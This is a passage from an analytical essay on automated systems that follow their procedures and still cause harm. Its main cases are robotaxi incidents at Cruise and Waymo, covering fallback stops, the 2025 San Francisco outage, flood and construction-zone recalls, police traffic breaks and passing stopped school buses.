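A robot that follows instructions literally isn't especially predictable either. In one DynAfford task, a robot had to heat an egg in a microwave that was already in use. The original planner kept attempting actions that couldn't work and failed after 797 steps. With the added module, the robot waited for the microwave and finished in 206 steps. The module can only postpone an action and first do something that makes the action possible. It never replaces the user's instruction, so a user who knows these limits has a fair idea of what the robot might do.

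A robot can also avoid guessing by asking the user, but it first has to notice that it needs to ask. In one Butter-Bench task, the user had left his marked place on the map, and the robot had to notice that he was gone and ask where he was. The instructions didn't mention his absence. Each of the six models failed all five of its trials, while the human operators always succeeded. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests a wider range of requests that a robot shouldn't simply carry out, including ones that could refer to several objects, ones that assume something false about the room, and ones that are physically impossible, such as putting an object into a container smaller than itself.

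Waiting for an answer does little harm when a robot is standing in a corridor with a tray of butter. It may do more harm in the middle of cooking, because a robot that halts after turning on a burner leaves the burner on.

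## Driverless cars that stop as designed and cause harm by stopping

A driverless car that stops partway through a trip stops in traffic. When it can't continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists the usual reasons: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, a human driver who ignores a request to take over, or a move outside the conditions the system was built for.

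Engineers usually cite the definition of "minimal risk condition" in J3016, SAE International's vocabulary of driving automation. In the edition that the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces, a vehicle reaches this condition "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes the 2021 edition, which gives the same aim and describes a "stable stopped" condition. He points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. SAE International (2021) wrote it to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". A company therefore can't defend a particular stop as safe just because it fits the definition.

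The definition also mentions only crashes. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes without touching anything can satisfy it. BSI's broader wording covers the risk of "a collision or other loss".

The procedure is based on the assumption that a stationary car is a low-risk car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) divides this assumption into two beliefs, that less movement means fewer accidents and that other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Both are reasonable for a car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on. A blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) treats it as unclear whether a stop in an active traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition.

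### How a car decides where to stop

Companies publish little about their fallback rules. The most detailed set comes from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise's worst accident, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent's analysis includes Cruise's scale of "degraded states" for cars that malfunction.

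| State | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Nothing that affects its driving | Works until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Something in a safety system, but within tolerance | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | Enough performance to put its driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Part of its main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
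| DS5 | All of its main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car therefore pulls over if it still can, and stops in its lane only when it can no longer do anything better. The scale ranks responses by what the car can still do. Apart from the instruction about high-risk areas, it does not account for what the stopped car might obstruct.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how severe the impact was. It then chose between an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it moved out of active traffic before stopping.

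A driverless car may be unsure what to do even when nothing has malfunctioned. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote assistance in that case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the worker who answers gives advice but does not take control. The car stays where it is until it gets an answer or works out what to do, so a slow reply can prolong the stop.

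### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco, on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street. When the light changed, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian had started across it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

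The impact carried her over the Nissan and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent reconstructed what followed, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car is moving at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
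| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer because it detects something in its path |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
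| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

During the pullover, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It concluded that the car moved a second time because its software misjudged where the car had hit her. Just before contact, she was so low and close that the lidar sensors used to track objects could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was designed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

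The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so its software determined that the car still had to find a proper place to stop.

Both of those errors were in what the car took to be true, which is separate from the rule it then applied. Exponent notes that losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference, because Cruise's software responded to any object other than a vehicle as it would to a person. The rule allowed the car to drive on after hitting something it was treating as a possible person, if the contact seemed to be at the car's side. Presumably the designers expected somebody hit there to end up beside the car. A recorded side impact served as a sign that nobody was underneath, much as a compressed shock absorber served as a sign that the A320 had landed.

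A different rule would have kept the car still despite both errors. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be under the car. He also recommends a brief wait for remote staff, but this car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise's remote workers connected within five seconds of the impact, and by then the car was already pulling over. One of them recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps".

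Whether the fallback worked as written depends on which wording counts as the procedure. The car complied if the procedure was "pull over when the collision software reports a side impact", but not if it was "stay put after a frontal impact with a person". In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, Cruise takes the second view and describes the pullover as not the "desired post-collision response". Neither wording required anyone to establish where the pedestrian was before the car moved, which is a requirement gap.

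The recall covered all 950 units of the driverless software. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise didn't explain in the filing whether the update improved the car's estimate of where it had hit someone, or made the car less likely to move when that estimate was uncertain. If the update only improved the estimate, a car could still move when the estimate was wrong.

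The pedestrian would still have been in danger if the car had stayed put. She was already under it after the first stop, and someone would have had to call rescuers to free her. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency dispatchers, who learned of the crash from a bystander about two minutes after it happened.

He also suggests that the pullover was hurried because Cruise's designers had a motive to clear the lane quickly. The company had been criticised repeatedly for cars that stopped and blocked streets. This is his inference, not a finding of the investigation. If he is right, pressure to keep cars from blocking streets helped to cause a much worse harm when this car moved.

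Most of these details come from documents that Cruise paid for and partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. Their account of the second movement is still fairly damaging to Cruise, but their account of the first impact is more favourable. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably not have avoided that impact, but it also calculated that the car could have avoided it if it had sent the brake command as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane.

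### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as human drivers are taught to, as a four-way stop where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

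Under the same rule, a car might occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says that they worked well in smaller outages. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of this outage without many problems, The Voice of San Francisco reports. But many cars were meeting dark signals at once, and by evening their requests were overwhelming the remote workers.

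A queue of this kind can get long even when demand is only slightly too high. Suppose that $n$ workers each take $m$ minutes to deal with a request, so that together they can handle $n/m$ requests a minute. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and $\lambda$ is greater than $n/m$, the backlog after $t$ minutes is

$$\left(\lambda - \frac{n}{m}\right)t.$$

In a made-up example, ten workers who each need a minute per request can handle ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute, a car gets its answer fairly soon. At 12 a minute, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car to send a request will wait 12 minutes. Real queues are less regular. A waiting car also makes no new requests, but it may block other cars and cause them to send requests.

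Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, a figure that city officials took from Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stops is probably the safer figure, because one car could have stopped several times. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, with no more than one per encounter, at least three-quarters of the encounters with dark signals would have involved no long stop.

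The remaining stops blocked fire engines and buses, as officials showed on video at the hearing, and people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand in at least 63 instances. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency workers waited 53 minutes for an answer. Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the outage, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic at some intersections, but the company accepts that its delayed responses contributed. It took its cars off the streets after the mayor called its chief executive.

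The individual cars failed even though they followed their procedure. They treated the signals as four-way stops, requested confirmation when unsure and waited for a reply. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The assumption that somebody would answer promptly proved false. It had held while requests were few and had unrelated causes, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request confirmation in the same hour.

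Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next blackout. A different event that confuses many cars at once could still fill the queue, unless the cars can also do something useful when no reply comes.

### An ambulance in Austin and a hundred cars in Wuhan

In early 2026, a Waymo car stopped in a road in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a nearby mass shooting. First responders had to steer the car out of the way. Tandon and colleagues, who take the case from an Axios report, write that three people died in the shooting and 14 were taken to hospital.

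They treat the obstruction as a result of the car's fallback behaviour. That would make it another case of a procedure working as written, but the evidence is thin. A news report of where a car stood can't establish why it stopped. The software might have detected an emergency scene and halted as intended, misjudged the road, or developed a fault. They also don't report how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay affected a patient. The case is still good evidence that a stationary car can obstruct urgent medical help.

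In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, which doesn't specify what malfunctioned. Stopping may still have been the intended response. Under Cruise's scale, a car that has lost its whole driving system is supposed to stop in its lane. If the Wuhan cars followed a similar rule, they stopped as designed, even though the malfunction that triggered the stop was a failure to comply with the design.

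Such a rule looks acceptable when engineers consider one car at a time, because a single stalled car is a nuisance that other drivers can go round. The reasoning fails when many cars depend on the same thing. Suppose that each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping during a given hour. If the causes are independent, the chance that 100 particular cars all stop in that hour is

$$\left(10^{-3}\right)^{100} = 10^{-300},$$

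which is zero for any practical purpose. But if every stop comes from one shared service, the chance that all 100 stop is the same one in a thousand as for a single car. A city could then expect such an event about once every six weeks of continuous operation. The numbers are invented, but they show why the safety of one stopped car reveals little about the safety of a stopped fleet. San Francisco had a smaller version in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach.

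### Sorting the incidents by cause

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 such reports and assigned each to one or two parts of a driverless car's software: perception, which detects and recognises what is around the car; planning, which decides where the car should go; and control, which carries out the plan through the steering, accelerator and brakes.

| Part they consider responsible | Incidents |
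|---|---|
| Perception | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | Cars that pulled over in severe weather partly blocked traffic, including a ramp |
| Control | A car that police had stopped for driving without headlights briefly moved off; about ten cars stopped together in North Beach |
| Perception and planning | A delivery robot blocked a fire engine; a car obstructed the ambulance in Austin |
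| Perception and control | A car drove away from police officers; the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian |
| Planning and control | Cars stopped suddenly; cars blocked emergency vehicles on the way to a mass shooting; cars repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes |

If cases shared between two headings are counted under both, control appears in seven of the 11 rows, planning in six and perception in five. These totals mean little because five of the rows come from a single legislative hearing in California, some describe a recurring complaint rather than one event, and several aren't about stopping at all. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the table is a small sample and not comprehensive. They also say it aims to be representative, but they don't describe a selection method that would make it so.

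The labels are also uncertain because they rest mostly on press reports and testimony rather than vehicle data. For example, Tandon and colleagues assign the Cruise case to perception and control, and elsewhere describe a sudden stop that "caused more harm". According to Exponent's analysis, the car located the pedestrian wrongly and then chose the wrong manoeuvre, errors that would usually count as perception and planning. The control system carried out the plan, and the car caused the additional injury by moving after it had stopped.

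The scheme also leaves out the people and arrangements outside the car. The queue of requests in San Francisco came from a shortage of people to answer them, not from a failure of perception, planning or control in any one vehicle. A company that checked only those three would have missed the shortage.

### When stopping is still the better choice

These cases don't show that an uncertain car should keep going. Driving through an emergency scene or into downed wires can do more harm than blocking a lane. Engadget reports that in July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled more than 100 vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. The pedestrian in the Cruise case also suffered additional injuries because the car moved when it should have stayed still.

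One can set out the comparison roughly. Let $p$ be the probability that the car will hit someone if it continues, and $H$ the harm of doing so. Let $b$ be the expected harm from braking, $c$ the harm done by each minute of obstruction, and $t$ the number of minutes that the car will stand there. Stopping is better when

$$pH > b + ct.$$

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* acknowledges that unexpected braking can lead a close-following driver to hit the car from behind. The harm from stopping, $c$, is close to zero on an empty shoulder and very high in front of an ambulance. No one has good figures for most of these quantities, and crash statistics omit obstructions that involve no collision, but the inequality still helps explain why the cases differ.

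After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, staying still was clearly right, because $p$ was high and waiting a few seconds for remote staff would barely have delayed other drivers. At a dark signal in San Francisco, $p$ was probably low for a car that had already stopped and checked the intersection, though waiting might still have been worthwhile if confirmation arrived within seconds. As the queue grew, $t$ went from seconds to minutes, and $c$ rose too because the streets were filling up. A stop that was sensible at first could therefore become more harmful than moving, and a rule applied only once won't account for that change.

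A car that drives into someone does most of the damage at once, while a car that blocks a street does more damage the longer it stays. People therefore have a chance to limit the harm from a blocked street, if they can reach the car or somebody who can direct it. This means a car that is uncertain has a good reason to stop at first, but only a weak reason to stay there for an hour.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to take instructions from people at the scene, such as a police officer waving traffic through. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. The test used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, and they doubt that the system would do as well in smoke or bad weather. Even at that accuracy, a car would misread about three gestures in every hundred. If it responded by driving into the scene, then instead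 of blocking the road it could cause the kind of harm that stopping was meant to prevent.

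## Driverless cars that keep to a route that is no longer safe

A driverless car can also do harm by keeping to a route that was safe when the software planned it but has since become dangerous, for example because a storm flooded an underpass or a road crew closed a lane. Waymo issued four recalls in 2026 after its cars drove on when they should have stopped or turned away. Waymo owns the cars and fixes them by changing their software or operating limits, so the recalls don't require a garage visit. It must still report each defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and these filings are the best public evidence of what went wrong.

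### How the route, the map and the sensors fit together

A driverless car's map records things that seldom change, such as lanes and speed limits. A route planner uses the map to choose which roads to take. The perception system detects what is on the road now, and another program picks the car's path for the next few seconds, keeping to the route if it can.

In its simplest form, the route planner looks for the quickest sequence of road sections, $P$, that reaches the destination:

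$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{e \in P} \hat c_e,$$

where $\hat c_e$ is the time that the map data predict for section $e$. A closed section ought to have an infinite cost. But its cost stays at the usual value until somebody updates the data, and in the meantime the planner goes on sending cars there. The first car to detect the closure may be approaching it at 65 mph.

That car has sensor data that point to a closure and a map that shows an open road. It can't always go by the sensors, or every stray cone and wet patch would bring it to a halt. Suppose that one mapped ramp in 10,000 is closed at any given time, and that what the sensors have picked up is 1,000 times likelier at a closed ramp than at an open one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the ramp is closed are

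$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1{,}000 \approx 0.1,$$

or about one chance in 11. Software that acts on the likelier possibility would drive on. Software that also weighs the harm would not, because a one-in-11 chance of meeting a road crew at speed is far too high. The numbers are invented, and Waymo's filings don't explain in general how its software resolves such conflicts. But the example shows how a car can detect a warning and still carry on.

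Waymo can also act before a car has to rely on its sensors, by changing the map or narrowing the conditions in which it allows a car to drive without a person on board.

### Water and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026), citing the San Antonio Express-News, reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

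The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to Waymo, a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road may slow down but not stop. The car apparently followed a rule like "slow down for water on a fast road" but missed the rule's purpose, which was to stay out of water that could carry it away. Of the four recalls, this one is the strongest candidate for software that worked as written, because the car detected the flooded lane. But Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so the software may have been designed to stop the car and failed to do so, which would make the episode non-compliance.

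Waymo also doesn't explain why the speed of the road mattered. The designers may have made the software less ready to stop on fast roads because of the risk of a rear-end collision. If so, their choice was better suited to shallow water, where slowing down helps a car keep its grip. Slowing down helps little once the water is deep enough to float the car.

Waymo put an interim remedy in place the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The effect is easiest to understand if one splits the risk in two:

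$$P(\text{car enters a flood}) = P(\text{car meets a flood}) \times P(\text{car enters} \mid \text{car meets a flood}).$$

The interim remedy makes a car less likely to meet a flood, but a car that does meet one on a fast road is as likely to drive in as before. The remedy therefore relies on a new assumption, that Waymo can predict where water will collect. It could fail if a cloudburst floods a road that has never flooded before. In its letter about the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and asked for a description of it.

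CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Texas and in Georgia, where it operates in Atlanta, because its cars were entering flooded streets. CBS doesn't date the individual entries, but if any in Atlanta happened after 20 April, the interim remedy failed to prevent them. CBS also doesn't report how fast the roads were or whether the cars detected the water. An Atlanta car might have repeated the San Antonio failure on a road that the new controls had missed, or it might not have detected the flood at all.

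Zoox's July recall was over robotaxis that could fail to identify smoke, and Engadget's description of the defect points to a perception fault. The car that drove into the emergency scene presumably followed a rule such as "continue while the road ahead is clear" and missed the rule's purpose, which was to keep it out of dangerous places where emergency crews were working. Adding a rule about smoke can't help a car that doesn't identify the smoke, though a stricter rule about stopping might have saved the Waymo car in San Antonio.

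### Closed ramps and road works

On one day in April, five Waymo cars or groups of cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Another had done so eight days earlier. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. The cars kept to their planned route even though the ramps were closed to keep traffic away from the people working beyond them.

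But the filing also describes the construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about the closures before the cars arrived. If the map data had included them, the planner would have chosen other ramps and the cars would not have needed to recognise the signs. Similarly, some staff on the Mars Polar Lander project knew about the false contact signal, but the programmers had no description of it. Waymo doesn't say whether it had received the closure schedules.

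On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something its software ranked as worse, it failed despite following its priorities, because the priorities were wrong. If it didn't recognise the zone, its priorities weren't the cause. The filing doesn't specify which explanation applies to which cars, and the remedy doesn't settle the question, because Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities.

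Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his Waymo drove through a construction zone in May with signs and lights in view and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A car that had recognised the road works would probably not accelerate, so this ride looks more like a failure of recognition. But a passenger can't know what the software had detected, and a car might also speed up to get away from a hazard.

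The events came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars that share a map and a program can fail at the same time, like the robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after each cluster.

The Waymo recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The company began updating them on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improves recognition, sets new priorities and makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. The ramp calculation supports this last change, because the car acts on a dangerous possibility before it becomes the most likely explanation. Waymo also made changes outside the car to better identify planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car enters one.

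Whether the cars "worked as written" also depends on whether anyone wrote the priorities down. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman, 2026) asks, without answering, whether Waymo's trouble making quick fixes work is a drawback of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. In such a system, a "priority" may be only a pattern in the network's behavior, which engineers can't correct by editing a line of code.

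### The California freeway ban

Cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It summarises the company's filing in a mocking tone and is a weaker source than the filing itself. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the dates of the two incidents that prompted the state to act.

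| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The DMV's order becomes public, and Waymo suspends driverless freeway trips in all its US markets |
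| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where people direct traffic |

The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were at work. CBS News reports that the department complained that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. To return to the freeways, Waymo must first give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things, and the department will then review the corrections. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that its service on surface streets continues.

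In *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Waymo says a defect may cause a car, in unusual circumstances, to enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy.

That description covers two failures, entering the closed lane and staying in it. A car might enter because it missed the cones, because its software ranked another hazard higher, or because its planned route led there and nothing overrode the plan. The published accounts don't identify the cause. Once inside, the car may have no good option, since stopping could block the crew's trucks and leaving could mean driving between cones into fast traffic. A rule against entering closed lanes is therefore incomplete unless it also covers what a car should do if it is already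 in one. The record supports the conclusion that the cars kept driving along their lanes and failed to serve the purpose of the closure, but it doesn't establish whether the software worked as written. Driving into a marked closure is also ordinarily illegal, although the DMV based its order on the danger to workers.

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre that many drivers have never encountered. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that one or more Highway Patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This usually opens a gap that lets a crew ahead clear debris or a crash. No sign marks the closure, which moves along the road with the police.

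The Waymo tried to get past. AutoSpies adds that it briefly used the shoulder, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. If the car treated the patrol vehicles as slow traffic, it might have been following an ordinary rule for overtaking. But the break was meant to keep the road ahead empty, and as Hogan points out, a car that gets through is driving towards people who think the road is closed. The Los Angeles Times says the car reportedly failed to comply with a law enforcement vehicle, which would mean it disobeyed the police whatever rules its software followed. None of these accounts establishes whether the software failed to recognise the patrol cars or recognised them and misjudged what they were doing.

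One possible explanation, based on the wording of the June recall, is that the update may not have applied to a traffic break outside a construction zone. It improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV [autonomous vehicle] detects that it may be in a construction zone", but a traffic break can happen on an open stretch of freeway with no construction in sight. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, gave a more general explanation in a television interview quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway, but "many times, it can't understand context".

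### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times's shorter account agrees that the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

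The car's behaviour fits the first of these two rules better than the second:

- Wait while an officer who is signalling "stop" is in view.
- Wait from the moment an officer signals "stop" until an officer signals "go".

The two rules produce the same behaviour as long as the car can see the officer, so a test in which nothing blocks the car's view cannot distinguish them. When a passing van blocks the view, the officer's order lapses under the first rule but stays in force under the second. The first rule works only if an officer who is still in charge stays visible. At a busy intersection the officer often doesn't, because the traffic being waved through passes between the officer and the waiting car.

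If Waymo's engineers wrote something like the first rule, the car followed the rule but failed the purpose of the signal, which was to keep the car out of the way until the officer had cleared a path. The car would still have disobeyed an order that was in force. But the published accounts describe only what the car did. The software may instead have stored the order and then lost it through a fault, or mistaken another movement for permission to go.

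The second rule also has a weakness, because an officer may leave without signalling to every waiting car. A car that followed the rule strictly would then stay at the intersection indefinitely, like the cars that waited for a reply during the San Francisco blackout. The rule needs a way for the order to expire, such as a check with remote staff once the car has not seen the officer for a minute. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The news reports don't describe how the new software decides that an officer has gone.

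### School buses and an explicit law

The rule a car should follow is clearer with school buses than in the flood and construction cases, because the law states it. In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped when a school bus stops and displays its signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) cites the section of the state's transportation code that requires this. A car that drives past such a bus skips a required step and so fails to comply with the law, even if its software carried out every instruction it contained.

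A rule meant to help school buses was part of the reason Waymo's cars passed them while children might be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

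The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025. In that release, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Cars then began to misclassify themselves as obstructing a bus when they should have waited. A software update to Amazon's drones similarly made an old landing rule unsafe. The bus filing indicates that the Waymo software's estimate that it was impeding the bus was often wrong, and that its priorities let that estimate override the requirement to remain stopped. Waymo's remedy changed the priorities so that the software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

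The first event that Waymo knew of happened on 22 September 2025, and it knew of 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions had occurred. After a media report, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed the new software on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the earlier version, which had been on 3,067 vehicles.

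Cars continued to pass buses after the update. The incident that investigators have described in most detail happened in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB investigators used video to reconstruct it:

1. A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle had done so.
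3. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus.
6. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hit. The car was right to stop, and it drove on only after a person gave it a false answer. Its procedure seems to have been to stop, send a question to a person and act on the reply, and it carried out all three steps. The reply came in time but was wrong, whereas the problem in the San Francisco blackout was that replies came too late.

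NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No" or what pictures the worker had. Even so, letting either answer decide whether the car waits is a weakness, because a mistaken "yes" causes a short wait, while a mistaken "no" may send a car past children who are crossing. Waymo could require stronger evidence before acting on a "no", for example by keeping the car still whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. That would sometimes hold a car behind a bus with a broken arm, but the delay is minor by comparison.

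Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, which supports part of Waymo's defence. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident it performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. He pointed out that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the Austin school district. That number can't be compared directly with the roughly two dozen violations by Waymo cars, because people drive far more of the cars on Austin's roads. Even if Waymo's violation rate were lower, that wouldn't make any individual passing legal.

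In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, a restriction like the one the company had yet to devise for floods. This would have prevented the encounters whatever the software did. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted by CBS News, but it agreed to meet the district and said its performance had improved materially since the update.

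More incidents followed. One on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports another on 25 March, while children were boarding. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' Reuters report, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), says that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had declared the update complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. They may not all have the same cause, because changing how the software ranks priority vehicles would not have corrected the remote worker's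 answer on 12 January.

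## Finding the missing requirement in incident records

A tester who works from a specification checks whether an agent did what the document requires. Write $C$ for the set of runs that comply with the procedure and $P$ for the set of runs that achieve its purpose. A failure despite compliance belongs to

$$C \setminus P,$$

the runs that comply and still miss the purpose. A test that reports only whether a run belongs to $C$ passes every one of them. A million such tests would give a very good estimate of how often the agent complies, but no information about how often compliance is enough.

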